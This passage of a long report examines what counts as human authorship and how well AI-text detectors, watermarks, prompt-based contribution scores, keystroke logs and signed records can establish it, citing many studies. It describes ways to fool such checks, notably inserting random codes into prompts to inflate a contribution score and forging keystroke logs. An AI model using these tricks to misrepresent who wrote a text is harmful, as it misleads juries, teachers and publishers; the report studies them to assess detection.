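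Under the causal rule, by contrast, Kogan's contribution to the plot does not count unless she also chose words. The court's test differs because the court was deciding whose creative work the screenplay was, and a story includes more than its wording.

### What philosophers require of an author

Philosophers have tried to define authorship independently of the law. In *Art and Intention* (2005), Paisley Livingston defines an author, roughly, as someone who intentionally makes an utterance in order to express or communicate something. He counts novels and films as utterances. Adam is plainly an author on this view, since he wrote his letter to tell the judge that he was sorry.

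Intention explains why the spilled paint has no author and why Slater's monkey probably isn't an author. It is less helpful in Ben's case, because he intended to produce a letter expressing remorse and deliberately acted to bring it about. To exclude him, we have to say that *making* a letter includes settling its wording, and then we are relying on control again.

Livingston thinks that joint authors must share the aim of making a single work and fit their plans together to achieve it. Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen, in *We Did It* (2010), argue that coauthors need something stronger, a joint commitment to create the work. They take this idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. If two people have jointly committed to a walk, neither can just wander off, because the other would be entitled to complain. On this view, people who supply parts of a work without such a commitment are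 mere contributors.

This explains Omar's position well, since he corrected a word and had no further obligation to the notice. It may also explain why Lish seems more like an intruder than a coauthor in the weeks when Carver was begging him to stop the book, even though Lish had chosen many of its words. Frank and his ghostwriter might count as coauthors because they undertook the memoir together, even if Frank chose almost none of the wording.

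A shared commitment is therefore weak evidence of where the words came from. Requiring one may also exclude too many people. Strangers who improve the same online encyclopedia article over ten years may never have made any commitment to each other, but it would be odd to conclude that the article has only contributors and no authors.

### Answering for a text

Another view treats responsibility as central to authorship. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes writing the paper with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The model connected his question to existing theory, proposed structures and titles, found possible literature and generated parts of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, checked the sources, corrected errors in the mathematics and rewrote most sections.

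Schnell concludes that "contribution and authorship are different roles". Mathematicians have long used software for difficult symbolic calculations, and nobody lists the software as an author. A language model can contribute much more, including wording and ideas, but Schnell doesn't think this makes it an author. Scholarly authorship also involves accountability for a paper's claims, its errors and the decision to publish it, and Schnell alone accepts that accountability.

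A good reason not to list GPT-5.6 Pro as a coauthor is that it can't be held accountable for the paper the way Schnell can. If the paper contains a false theorem, readers can demand an explanation from him, and he can lose his reputation over it.

A person can be accountable for a text without writing it. A minister is accountable for a statement his speechwriter wrote, and a newspaper editor may have to resign over an article she only approved. If accountability were enough for authorship, both would be authors, and anyone could become the author of a machine's text by signing it.

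Schnell doesn't claim that accountability is enough for authorship, and his own case doesn't depend on that claim, because he rewrote most of the paper. The sensible reading is that scholarly authors must both contribute and answer for the result. The main guidelines for medical journals already require an author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Requiring both contribution and accountability excludes the model, which can't be accountable, as well as an editor who merely approved the paper. It remains difficult to decide how much contribution is enough.

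Schnell also separates authorship from obeying the rules. A student can be the author of an essay and still have used help that her teacher had forbidden. A prize jury can therefore disqualify a story for breaking the rules without claiming that the entrant isn't its author. Rule-breaking is a less damaging charge and often easier to establish.

### Human words without an author, and an author without human words

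A text can come entirely from people and still have no author under copyright law. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court refused copyright protection for the white pages of a rural telephone directory. The company's staff had compiled the listings, but putting names in alphabetical order took no creativity. The directory would still count as human-written under the causal rule.

A work can also have a human author when no person chose any of its words. Suppose Ben has a chatbot write 500 short poems, picks out 40, and arranges them to tell the story of a marriage. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated material can be human authorship. Ben could therefore be the author of the arrangement, even though no line in the book counts as human-written under the causal rule.

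By January 2026 the copyright office had granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI. A registered book may contain a lot of machine-written text, so a corpus builder shouldn't treat registration as proof that a person wrote it.

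## Why the finished text cannot show who caused its words

The causal rule depends on how a text was produced, and different processes can produce exactly the same text. Prize juries and publishers therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether a person chose its words, so they have to rely on disclosures.

### One text with several histories

Schnell writes *Z* for the complete history of how a document came about and *X* for the finished text. A rule *g* assigns the history a label *Y*, such as "human" or "AI", so that *Y* = *g*(*Z*). The causal rule is one possible *g*. A judge or a detector has only *X* from which to infer *Y*.

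No method that uses only the text *X* can always get the label *Y* right if two histories with different labels lead to the same text. Adam's and Ben's letters of remorse are identical but have different labels, so any such method must be wrong about one of the two men.

Clara's notice has even more possible histories, because she or a machine could have supplied each of its 12 words. That makes 4,096 combinations, and Clara supplied every word in only one of them. Many of the others are far-fetched, but the notice would read the same in all of them.

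The people who train and test a detector also have to choose a rule *g* for labeling their example texts. Schnell warns that a detector can be very accurate by that rule even if the rule has little to do with what the detector's users want to know. For example, if the testers label lightly edited texts "human", they would count a detector as correct when it calls Clara's notice human, while a jury applying the strict causal rule would count the same result as a mistake.

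### How large the error can be

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, calculate how wrong a judge who sees both the text and the recorded prompt can be about how much a person contributed. Suppose the record shows that Ben pasted a complete letter into a chatbot, asked it to correct the commas, and got back the letter with only that change. The record would be the same whether he had written the letter himself, and so contributed all of its words, or copied it from another chatbot and contributed none.

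If we count his contribution as 1 in the first history and 0 in the second, the judge has to pick one number for both:

- If she picks 1, she is exactly right in the first history and wrong by 1 in the second.
- If she picks 0.8, she is wrong by 0.2 in the first and by 0.8 in the second.
- If she picks 0.5, she is wrong by 0.5 in both.

The two errors always add up to at least 1, so the larger one is at least 0.5. More generally, if the evidence fits both a history in which the person contributed *c*₁ and one in which the person contributed nothing, any estimate is wrong by at least *c*₁/2 in one of them, and choosing the estimate at random does not lower this bound.

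The records that seem to prove the most therefore allow the largest errors. If Ben's prompt could account for at most a tenth of the wording, the judge can keep her error to 0.05 by guessing 0.05. The complete letter he pasted in looks like much better evidence of his work, but it allows an error of up to 0.5.

A judge who sees only the text can't do better than one who also sees the prompt. Every history that fits both the prompt and the text also fits the text alone, so removing the prompt can add possible histories but can't rule any out. The judge with the prompt could also ignore it and use a text-only method, so the bound on her applies to text-only methods too.

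Amin and colleagues' proof, which they call elementary, concerns only the worst case. If hardly anybody pasted a letter from one chatbot into another, a judge who always guessed 1 would seldom be wrong. How often a judge is wrong depends on how common the different histories are.

### The best possible detector

Suppose that people and a chatbot write equally many letters, and that every letter consists of one of two sentences:

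| Letter | Share of people's letters | Share of the chatbot's letters |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry." | 70% | 20% |
| "I am ashamed." | 30% | 80% |

A detector using these figures should label the first letter human-written and the second machine-written. It will mislabel 30% of people's letters and 20% of the chatbot's, an average error of 25%. No other rule for these letters has a lower average error.

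Schnell gives the general formula. The total variation, TV, measures how different the two sources are. To calculate it, one takes the difference between the two shares for each possible text, adds up the differences and halves the result. Here it is half of 0.5 + 0.5, which is 0.5. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible average error is

½ × (1 − TV)

which again gives 25%. If TV is 0, the detector can only guess. If TV is 1, it never has to make a mistake, but that requires that no text could come from both sources.

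Longer texts usually make detection easier. If each letter contained three such sentences and the writer picked each one independently, the best detector would go by the majority, and its error would fall to 16%. Real sentences aren't independent, so extra text may reduce the error by less than this, but it can't make the best possible detector worse.

This limit concerns how often a detector is wrong over many texts, and for long texts it may almost never be wrong. The limit that Amin and colleagues prove instead concerns a single text that could have come about in two ways, and it remains even if one of those ways is very rare. Even a detector with an error rate of one in a million gives Adam and Ben the same answer.

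The formula also assumes fixed probabilities for human writing, but people write in many different ways. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. ChatGPT's edits made the essays look more human partly because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

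Those detectors are out of date. Even at the time, another group built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. An error rate therefore depends on the kind of writing being tested as well as on the detector.

People may also change how they write because of detectors. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw lost a possible client after detectors flagged a sample that she says she wrote herself. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas to look more human, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*

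### How often a flag is right

Even if a jury knows a detector's error rates, it can't tell how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written without knowing how common machine-written texts are. Schnell's example is a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. For 10,000 essays, the results depend heavily on how many come from machines:

| Machine-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
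|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The detector is the same in both rows. When machine-written essays are rare, it flags more human essays than machine-written ones, even though it flags only a small share of the human essays and a large share of the machine-written ones.

The problem shrinks if false flags are rare enough. According to *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), the company behind the detector Pangram reports that version 4 catches over 99% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.004% of human text. At those rates, more than 99% of flags would be right even if only 1% of essays came from machines. If people had written all 7,806 stories entered for the 2026 Commonwealth prize, Schnell's detector would have wrongly flagged about 390. Pangram would probably have flagged none, if its reported rate holds for short stories.

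### Detectors often work

Tests by other people also suggest that Pangram seldom flags human prose. Visokay and colleagues ran version 4 on 20,100 web pages from their study's control period, when there should have been almost no machine text, and it flagged two. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), version 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents without flagging any fully human ones. The same paper finds that general-purpose language models can also detect machine-written text, and that more capable models do it better.

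Results depend heavily on the detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports how five detectors scored ten of the Guild's own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram estimated 0% AI content for every article, and Originality.ai never went above 1%. Grammarly's detector gave 0% for eight articles and 7% and 9% for the other two. ZeroGPT's estimates ranged from 5.3% to 76.3%, and Sidekicker's from 71% to 100%. The test included no machine-written text, so it measures only false alarms, and a program that always returned 0% would have scored perfectly.

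A larger study, published in June 2026 according to NPR, covered both kinds of mistake. It compared four detectors on 160 academic papers, 40 in each of four groups. Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It detected AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and machine sections, and in 37 of the 40 in which the researchers had disguised the machine sections. They did this with a prompt meant to make the sections read more like student writing, although NPR describes the papers as rewritten by a human. The result therefore doesn't show how well Pangram detects machine text that a person has rewritten.

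The other three detectors did badly on the papers that a program had written entirely. Their average estimates of the machine-written share were 14% or less, while Pangram's was 86%.

Even good detectors miss some machine-written text. The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages in which language models imitated particular authors. The detectors were nearly perfect on plain machine text but missed up to one in five of the imitations, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. In scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29%. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram caught about 71% of the machine texts in languages other than English in their tests.

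Mathematical proofs are harder still. Huang and colleagues removed proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had models fill the gaps, so they had a human and a machine version of each proof. Pangram caught only about a third of the proofs by the strongest models. A detector the researchers trained for this task, using images of the page, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages. So the machine proofs contained clues that Pangram missed. A better detector can get closer to the lowest possible error, but it can't go below it.

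### Grading how much a program edited

Most of this report's test cases mix a person's words with a program's, so a verdict of "human" or "AI" isn't much use for them. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how much a program had changed a text. They had language models edit human texts from before 2022, using a list of 303 instructions, and measured how much each edited version differed in content from its original. They then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone.

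EditLens sorted texts into human, machine-edited and machine-generated with 90.2% accuracy. The researchers, most of whom work for Pangram's maker, applied nine of Grammarly's editing instructions to human texts. Texts edited with "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, while those edited with "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" got the highest. The minimal correction and the full rewrite of Elena's sentence about the ship differ in the same way.

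But the amount of change does not show how many words a program chose. If a program replaces every word of a paragraph with a synonym, Thai and colleagues still regard the authorship as mixed, because the ideas remain the person's. Under the causal rule, none of the new words is the person's, yet the measured distance might be fairly small because the meaning has hardly changed.

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closer to what the causal rule requires, because their program scores every word. They aligned each edited text with its original, labelled each word as kept, substituted or inserted, and trained the program to predict which words an AI had edited. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, the program scores the edited one higher about 88.5% of the time. It also distinguishes machine editing from human editing. The average score for the whole text stayed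 at about 0.01 when people revised their own drafts, but was 0.59 when machines revised the same texts.

That is impressive for a program that never sees the original, but it would be risky to rely on the score of any single word, because the score also depends on the surrounding words. When professional writers edited machine-written paragraphs, the scores fell by an average of 0.31 in the passages they had changed and 0.11 in the passages they had left alone, even though the origin of the words in the untouched passages was the same as before. Bao and colleagues say that their method can't establish authorship with certainty and shouldn't be the only basis for a serious decision about someone.

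On average, several detectors give higher scores to more heavily edited text. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* reports these average estimates of AI content:

| Text | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Lightly edited by AI | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Heavily edited by AI | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| Written by AI from bullet points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
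| Written entirely by AI | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

Scores for individual texts vary widely around these averages. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero scored abstracts that people had written and AI had then improved. A quarter scored 2% or less, and another quarter scored about 80% or more. An entrant who had used AI this way could get almost any score.

Light editing can also set off detectors that almost never flag untouched human text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but after a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The paper treats this as a risk to honest writers who follow the rules on permitted editing. Under the causal rule, such a flag is a mistake only if the model corrected the writer's words without replacing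 any of them.

A jury could try to catch mixed texts by treating every "mixed" result as a sign of AI use, but then it would accuse more honest entrants. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

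### A typical history and this one

Good average results don't show what happened in a particular case. In Thai and colleagues' mathematics, an ideal EditLens would give each text the average amount of editing across all the originals that could have led to it, weighted by how likely each original is.

Suppose 1,000 people submit the same short paragraph, which 900 of them wrote themselves and 100 copied from a chatbot. The best estimate of the machine's share is 10%. That is right for the group as a whole but wrong for every person in it, because the true share is 0% for 900 of them and 100% for the rest. Amin and colleagues say a stronger model cannot help here, because it "learned which history is typical, not which one occurred."

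The study of 160 papers shows a milder version of this. Pangram estimated that the mixed papers were 45.5% machine-written on average, close to the true average of 46.3%. But the researchers counted an estimate for a mixed paper as correct if it fell between 32.1% and 63.1%, the lowest and highest true shares in the group. They would have accepted an estimate of 60% for a paper that was 35% machine-written.

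Srivastava's measure of doubt about a text's origin, authorship entropy, has the same limitation. Srivastava calculates it from the probabilities of the possible authors. It is 1 bit if a person and a chatbot are equally likely to have written the text, and about 0.08 bits if one of them is 99% likely to have written it. Adam's and Ben's letters would get the same value, because the measure describes how uncertain a reader should be, not what either man did.

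Someone could fairly object that no evidence is certain and that courts convict people on probabilities. If a very accurate detector flags an entire novel, the jury has good reason to suspect that a program wrote much of it and to ask the author for drafts. It would be silly to ignore the flag just because a human could conceivably have written the same text.

The jury needs more than a resemblance to machine writing before it can accuse a named person. According to Schnell, the resemblance may be good evidence that a program produced the text, but it takes further evidence to show that this particular entrant used the program, and more again to show that doing so broke the rules. If Mia Ballard's account of how *Shy Girl* was edited is true, a flag could correctly identify a program's writing in the book and still lead people to think, wrongly, that she had used the program.

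A corpus builder can stop much earlier, because she doesn't need to be right about any particular page. If she knows a detector's error rates on her kind of text, she can estimate how much machine text remains after filtering and decide whether it is too much.

### One accepted word

Detectors are least useful when a writer accepts a single suggested word, as Clara did when she tapped "meet" instead of typing "gather". The keyboard suggests likely words, so an accepted suggestion looks just like ordinary writing.

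Suppose that 100 people write such a notice without a keyboard's suggestions and 50 use "meet". Another 100 see "meet" suggested, and 60 use it, because ten who would have written something else tap the suggestion. Of the 110 notices that contain "meet", only ten contain it because of the suggestion. Nothing about the word distinguishes those ten from the other 100.

Some words are better clues than far more ordinary ones like "meet", "discuss" and "revised". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27.1 times as often in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times as often. But if only 1% of the writing in a collection were machine-edited, about four out of five uses of "notably" would still be in text that no machine had edited.

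More training is unlikely to solve this, because some developers train their detectors to ignore such small changes. Thai and colleagues labelled a text as human if editing had moved it less than a set distance from the original, since a detector can't pick up a single added comma or corrected typo. That suits their purpose, but a "human" verdict from such a detector can't show that a person chose every word, which the strict causal rule requires.

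### What a watermark adds

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its wording. In a well-known 2023 design by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model uses the preceding word and a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two groups, often called green and red, and makes green words somewhat more likely. The division changes with every word, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

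If the groups are equally large, about 100 words in a 200-word letter will be green by chance. Suppose Ben's chatbot used such a watermark and 150 of the 200 words in his letter are green. A count that high would occur by chance less than once in a billion letters. The watermark would remain if he copied the letter out by hand, because it is in the choice of words.

In Schnell's terms, a watermark changes the probabilities of machine text, which makes the two sources easier to tell apart. It would also make a chance match between Adam's letter and Ben's extremely unlikely. This is better than judging by style, especially for long texts copied without changes.

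Short texts and small edits remain a problem. If nine of the 12 words in Clara's notice were green, that would be weak evidence, because at least nine would be green by luck about 7% of the time. The single word "meet" would be green by luck half the time.

A missing watermark proves even less, because the writer may have used a model that doesn't add one or had a second program paraphrase the text. Amin and colleagues also mention theoretical results suggesting that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it.

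Even a clear watermark doesn't show who chose each word. If Ben has the chatbot change "sorry" to "ashamed", he chose that word, but the watermark applies to the whole letter and doesn't show which words he asked for. If Frank has a watermarking model turn his recordings into a chapter, the watermark would show that a program produced the chapter, but not which phrases came from him.

Someone would have to compare the chapter with the recordings to find those phrases. Schnell makes the same distinction between a watermark, which changes the machine's text, and a signed record of how the text was produced, which the judge can examine in addition to the text.

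## Checking the rule from records of the writing

When readers doubted their winners, the Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize went through the writers' drafts. Drafts are process records, evidence that people or programs keep while making a text. These records vary widely in how much they show about individual words. Someone who used a chatbot can often produce the prompt, but it usually shows less than the other records do.

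### Scoring a prompt

A judge who has Ben's prompt can compare what he asked for with what he got. Some researchers have tried to turn this comparison into a contribution score, a number for how much of a text is due to the person rather than the model.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, base their score on surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is to a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1 in 4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum over its words. The score is

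1 − (surprisal of the text given the prompt) / (surprisal of the text without the prompt)

If a letter has a surprisal of 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. The prompt removes 60% of the model's uncertainty about the wording.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues had language models produce news articles, poems and abstracts from different amounts of human material. The models polished a complete human text, expanded a summary, or worked from only a title or a subject. The scores decreased in that order, as they should. Human annotators then judged which text in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution, and the score agreed with them in 96% of cases. But the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so this result is little evidence of how well the score ranks texts with closer scores.

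Even when the score works as intended, it measures something different from what the causal rule requires. Suppose "sorry" and "ashamed" each have a probability of 1 in 64 at some point in a letter, and Ben's prompt raises both to 1 in 4. The surprisal of "sorry" falls from 6 bits to 2, so the score attributes two-thirds of the word to Ben. But his prompt made "ashamed" more likely by the same amount, so it doesn't explain why the letter contains "sorry" rather than "ashamed". Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or authorship.

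### How random codes raise the score

Amin and colleagues found an easy way to inflate this score. They had seven language models write articles from the titles of 300 news items, and added a line of eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to each article. Then they scored the same text twice, once with the codes in the recorded prompt and once without them. Including the codes in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model, and raised the score of every one of the 2,100 articles. One model's articles scored 17% human without the codes in the prompt and 68% with them.

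This happens because the score is a weighted average in which each part of the text counts in proportion to its surprisal. Suppose an article has a surprisal of 400 units and a score of 0.40, and a line of codes at the end has a surprisal of 100 units and a score of 0.95. The codes account for a fifth of the total surprisal, so the score for the whole text is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

A model is very unlikely to guess a random code without the prompt, but it can copy the code if the prompt contains it. Codes therefore receive a lot of weight and nearly full credit, although they add nothing to the story.

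The trick also works when the model includes the codes in the article itself. On a set of 30 items, asking for eight codes along with the title raised the score by 20 points, while supplying a summary of the article instead of the title raised it by only 17. The result also depends on how much of the prompt the checker has seen. One model's articles averaged 85% human for a checker who had the full prompt and 15% for one who saw the request without the codes.

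The person did supply the eight codes, and in a laboratory protocol a code might be the most important thing on the page. Under the causal rule, the codes would count as her writing if she had made them up, but the sentences around them would not.

The attack has limits too. Random codes in a news story are conspicuous, and when Amin and colleagues tried subtler versions, such as requiring rare words, the score rose little or not at all. Adding codes to a human draft that a model had only polished didn't raise the score either, because it was already high. The score may therefore be good enough for studying how people use chatbots when nobody has a reason to cheat. A prize jury can't assume that, and it would also have to know who wrote the prompt, which it can't learn from a score.

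### Version histories

A version history is a series of saved copies of a document. If Elena's word processor kept one, a jury could find her clumsy sentence about the ship in one copy and the polished version in the next, and count the words that changed. The jury could then tell a corrected comma from a rewritten paragraph, but not who rewrote the paragraph, because Elena could have retyped it herself between the two copies or pasted it in from a chatbot.

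The dissertation *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* describes a replay platform that keeps a fuller history of the writing. It stores students' edits, everything they copied and pasted, and their conversations with ChatGPT, and uses this record to calculate a "Human Contribution Ratio". What students did is a better basis for a score than how predictable their wording is. The dissertation also found that essays that looked similar could come from fundamentally different ways of writing. Its groups included students who led the work throughout and students it calls "Vibe Writers".

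### What a keystroke log records

A keystroke log records each key press and its time, and a good one also records what the software did. *CoAuthor* (2022) is an early public collection of such logs, from 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. Each entry gives the event, the time and the state of the text. The logs show whether each insertion came from the user or the program. They also record when suggestions appeared, whether the writer moved up or down the list, and whether she picked a suggestion or dismissed them all. On average, the writers supplied 72.6% of the final text.

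Commercial products now collect similar records. Cursive logs students' keystrokes as they write (Thibault and Sorokin, 2024, *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*), and Turnitin's Clarity records the writing process.

A log that covered Clara's keyboard and every other tool she used would settle much of what is in dispute in the five test cases, but not all of it:

| Test case | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
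|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker | Clara typed "definately" and the phone changed it | Which word she meant, if the letters fit more than one |
| Predictive keyboard | She tapped "will" and "meet" | Whether she had already chosen either word |
| Grammar tool | She typed "talk about" and accepted "discuss" | Very little |
| Editor | "Revised" came from Omar's account | Whether Omar got the word from a program |
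| Ghostwriter | Somebody typed the memoir, with these pauses and changes | Who was typing, and whether the politician was dictating |

Logs are most useful with grammar tools, because the writer's own words are already on the screen when the program offers others. They are least useful with predictive keyboards, because no log contains the words the writer would have typed without the suggestions. Clara's log has the same kind of entry for "will" and "meet", even though she chose only "will".

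The timing of a tap is some evidence of whether the writer already had the word in mind. If Clara tapped "will" almost as soon as it appeared, she may well have been thinking of it, but someone who accepts whatever the keyboard offers also taps quickly. A keyboard could collect better evidence by suggesting words only after the writer types the first letter. If Clara typed "g", anyone reading the log could tell that she hadn't been about to write "meet". This would make the keyboard slower to use, and an "m" would still fit "meet", "move" and "merge".

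A log can also credit the writer with words that a program suggested. In one *CoAuthor* story, the writer accepted a sentence that introduced a "Dr. John" and then typed the name herself in later sentences. The log marks those later uses as hers. The same problem arose when Clara typed "revised" from memory after a chatbot had suggested it. Story writers reused about a fifth of the new names GPT-3 introduced, so this isn't rare. Another participant accepted a sentence containing "emminent" and corrected the spelling by hand, so some of the keystrokes were the writer's even though the program had supplied the word.

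A log records only what happens after it starts. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 869 logs of people editing scientific abstracts, some of which were written by humans and some by a model. Each log begins with a finished abstract on the screen, so a reader can't tell from the keystrokes whether a human or a model wrote it.

### Telling composing from copying out

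If a writer retypes a chatbot's text, the log records every letter as hers. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in how people type. People who are copying tend to type in long, steady runs, with fewer revisions and pauses for thought than people who are composing. In a 2024 study by Scott Crossley and colleagues, a program used such differences to distinguish copied essays from composed ones with 99% accuracy.

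Later studies show how much the result depends on what people do. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) trained a program to recognise sessions in which a writer pastes in nearly all of a document and then touches it up. It caught almost all such sessions and wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real sessions from the *CoAuthor* collection. However, the researchers had simulated the pasting sessions themselves, because no public collection of real ones exists. The program was also much worse at separating people who had accepted fewer than three suggestions from those who had accepted more.

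Davalos and Zhang see that weakness as an advantage because a teacher who permits some AI help doesn't want to catch it, but a jury applying the causal rule would want to know about any such help. In the real sessions, GPT-3 inserted text in small pieces that looked like ordinary writing, and 93% of the characters it inserted remained in the final text.

The error rates are higher when people copy or paraphrase by hand. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, had students answer questions alone and then with ChatGPT:

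| What the students did with ChatGPT's answer | Assisted answers missed | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it out | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| Paraphrased it | 15.9% | 26.3% |

When the researchers trained the same program on two other collections of typing data and tested it on their ChatGPT data, it missed 94.9% of the assisted answers. The paper uses the name of one error rate in two opposite senses, so the two error rates in each row of its results may be swapped. Either way, the program is too unreliable to support an accusation.

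Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, studied 69 Korean students as they composed, paraphrased and copied text. Paraphrases were the hardest to identify for both their programs and human judges. They are also hard to classify under the causal rule, because a student who rewords a chatbot's answer chooses many of the new words herself. A text that these studies count as cheating may therefore be largely human-written under the rule.

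*Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test, because its data come from a real exam, the Duolingo English Test. When set to flag 1% of honest answers, the program caught 41% of copied ones. At that setting, most of its flags would be wrong if one answer in a hundred were copied. Honest test takers from Eastern Asia were about 12 times as likely to be flagged as those from Northern America (about 2.8% compared with 0.2%), though Niu and colleagues call the differences between regions small.

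A more basic problem for the causal rule is that someone reading a log can tell that a writer was copying, but not whose words she copied. In one of the collections that Mehta and colleagues use as a stand-in for assisted writing, people were retyping texts they had written themselves. If Adam drafted his letter on paper and then typed a clean copy, every word would still be his. Pasting can be innocent too. Davalos and Zhang mention people who dictate or write in a different program first, so Jamir Nazir's normal way of working could resemble pasting from a chatbot.

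Logs can sometimes help show who was typing. *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* reports an error rate of 4.7% in deciding whether the same person typed two exam essays. Such a comparison could expose a ghostwriter who used the politician's account, but not one who emailed him the chapter to type up.

A jury might also compare an entrant's log with her earlier ones to look for a change in how she works, but a difference may just come from a change of topic. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing* cites earlier research in which only a few measures of typing stayed even moderately stable when the same people wrote on different topics.

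### Signed records

All of this assumes that the log is genuine. Mehta and colleagues generated false logs by taking typing rhythms from real sessions and fitting them to other texts. Two of their three detectors accepted more than 93% of the forgeries. After the researchers retrained them on forged examples, those two detectors caught all the forgeries, but a better forger might get past them.

A digital signature makes a log harder to change afterwards. The writing program reduces the log to a short code that depends on every character in it, then signs that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later deletes the entry that records Ben pasting his letter, the log no longer matches the signed code. Content credentials, a technical standard for attaching signed histories to files, work this way. A signed log of a tool's use also lets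 a judge see the complete prompt. This removes the disagreement over the random codes between someone who has the full prompt and someone who doesn't.

Amin and colleagues recommend signed logs, revision histories and content credentials because they rule out some of the possible histories of a text, though they can't rule out all of them. The signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the program signed it, but not that the record is complete. Ben can read the chatbot's letter on his phone and type it into a word processor that signs every keystroke. If he controls the computer, he might also feed false keystrokes to the program before it signs them.

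The absence of a signed record is weak evidence about how a text was written, because most honest writers don't have one. Also, copying the words of a signed document into a plain email does not copy the credentials.

### Writing under supervision

Supervision can deal with the second phone. The Duolingo test combines video of the test taker with a recording of her screen and keystrokes, and human supervisors review every session with the help of AI. The organiser can also switch off autocorrect, suggestions and grammar tools. Only this method avoids having to guess what the writer would have typed without them, because she does write without them. Clara would have written "gather" in her notice if her phone had offered no suggestions.

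People can still cheat by paying helpers to take over their computer by remote control, out of sight of the webcam, as Niu and colleagues describe. To find these helpers, the researchers look for sessions with the same typing and mouse habits. When set to wrongly link 1% of session pairs from different people, their program correctly links 89% of session pairs from the same person.

Human reviewers don't fully protect against the software's mistakes. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) planted false copying alerts in real exam sessions without telling the supervisors. The supervisors could recognise false alerts, but Belzak and colleagues also found confirmation bias and differences by the test taker's nationality.

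Supervision works for a five-minute exam answer but not for a novel. The judges of a prize could ask finalists to write a page under supervision and then compare it with their entries. That would give some idea of what each finalist can write, but it wouldn't show who chose the words of the entry, and many good writers write poorly when rushed and watched.

### Questioning the writer

The methods so far collect evidence during the writing. A judge can question the writer afterwards, which is useful in a dispute that nobody expected. Schnell quotes Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that a written text only ever gives the same answer when you question it. A judge who can talk to the writer can base each question on the last answer. Schnell compares this judge to the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to identify a machine by exchanging messages with it.

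A judge could ask Adam why his letter says "sorry" and not "ashamed". Adam may remember trying "ashamed" and finding it too grand. Ben has no such memory, but he could study the letter beforehand and invent a reason. Frank could probably discuss his ghostwritten chapter for an hour, because it is about his own life. Questioning therefore tests how well someone knows a text, and people can know a text well without having chosen its words.

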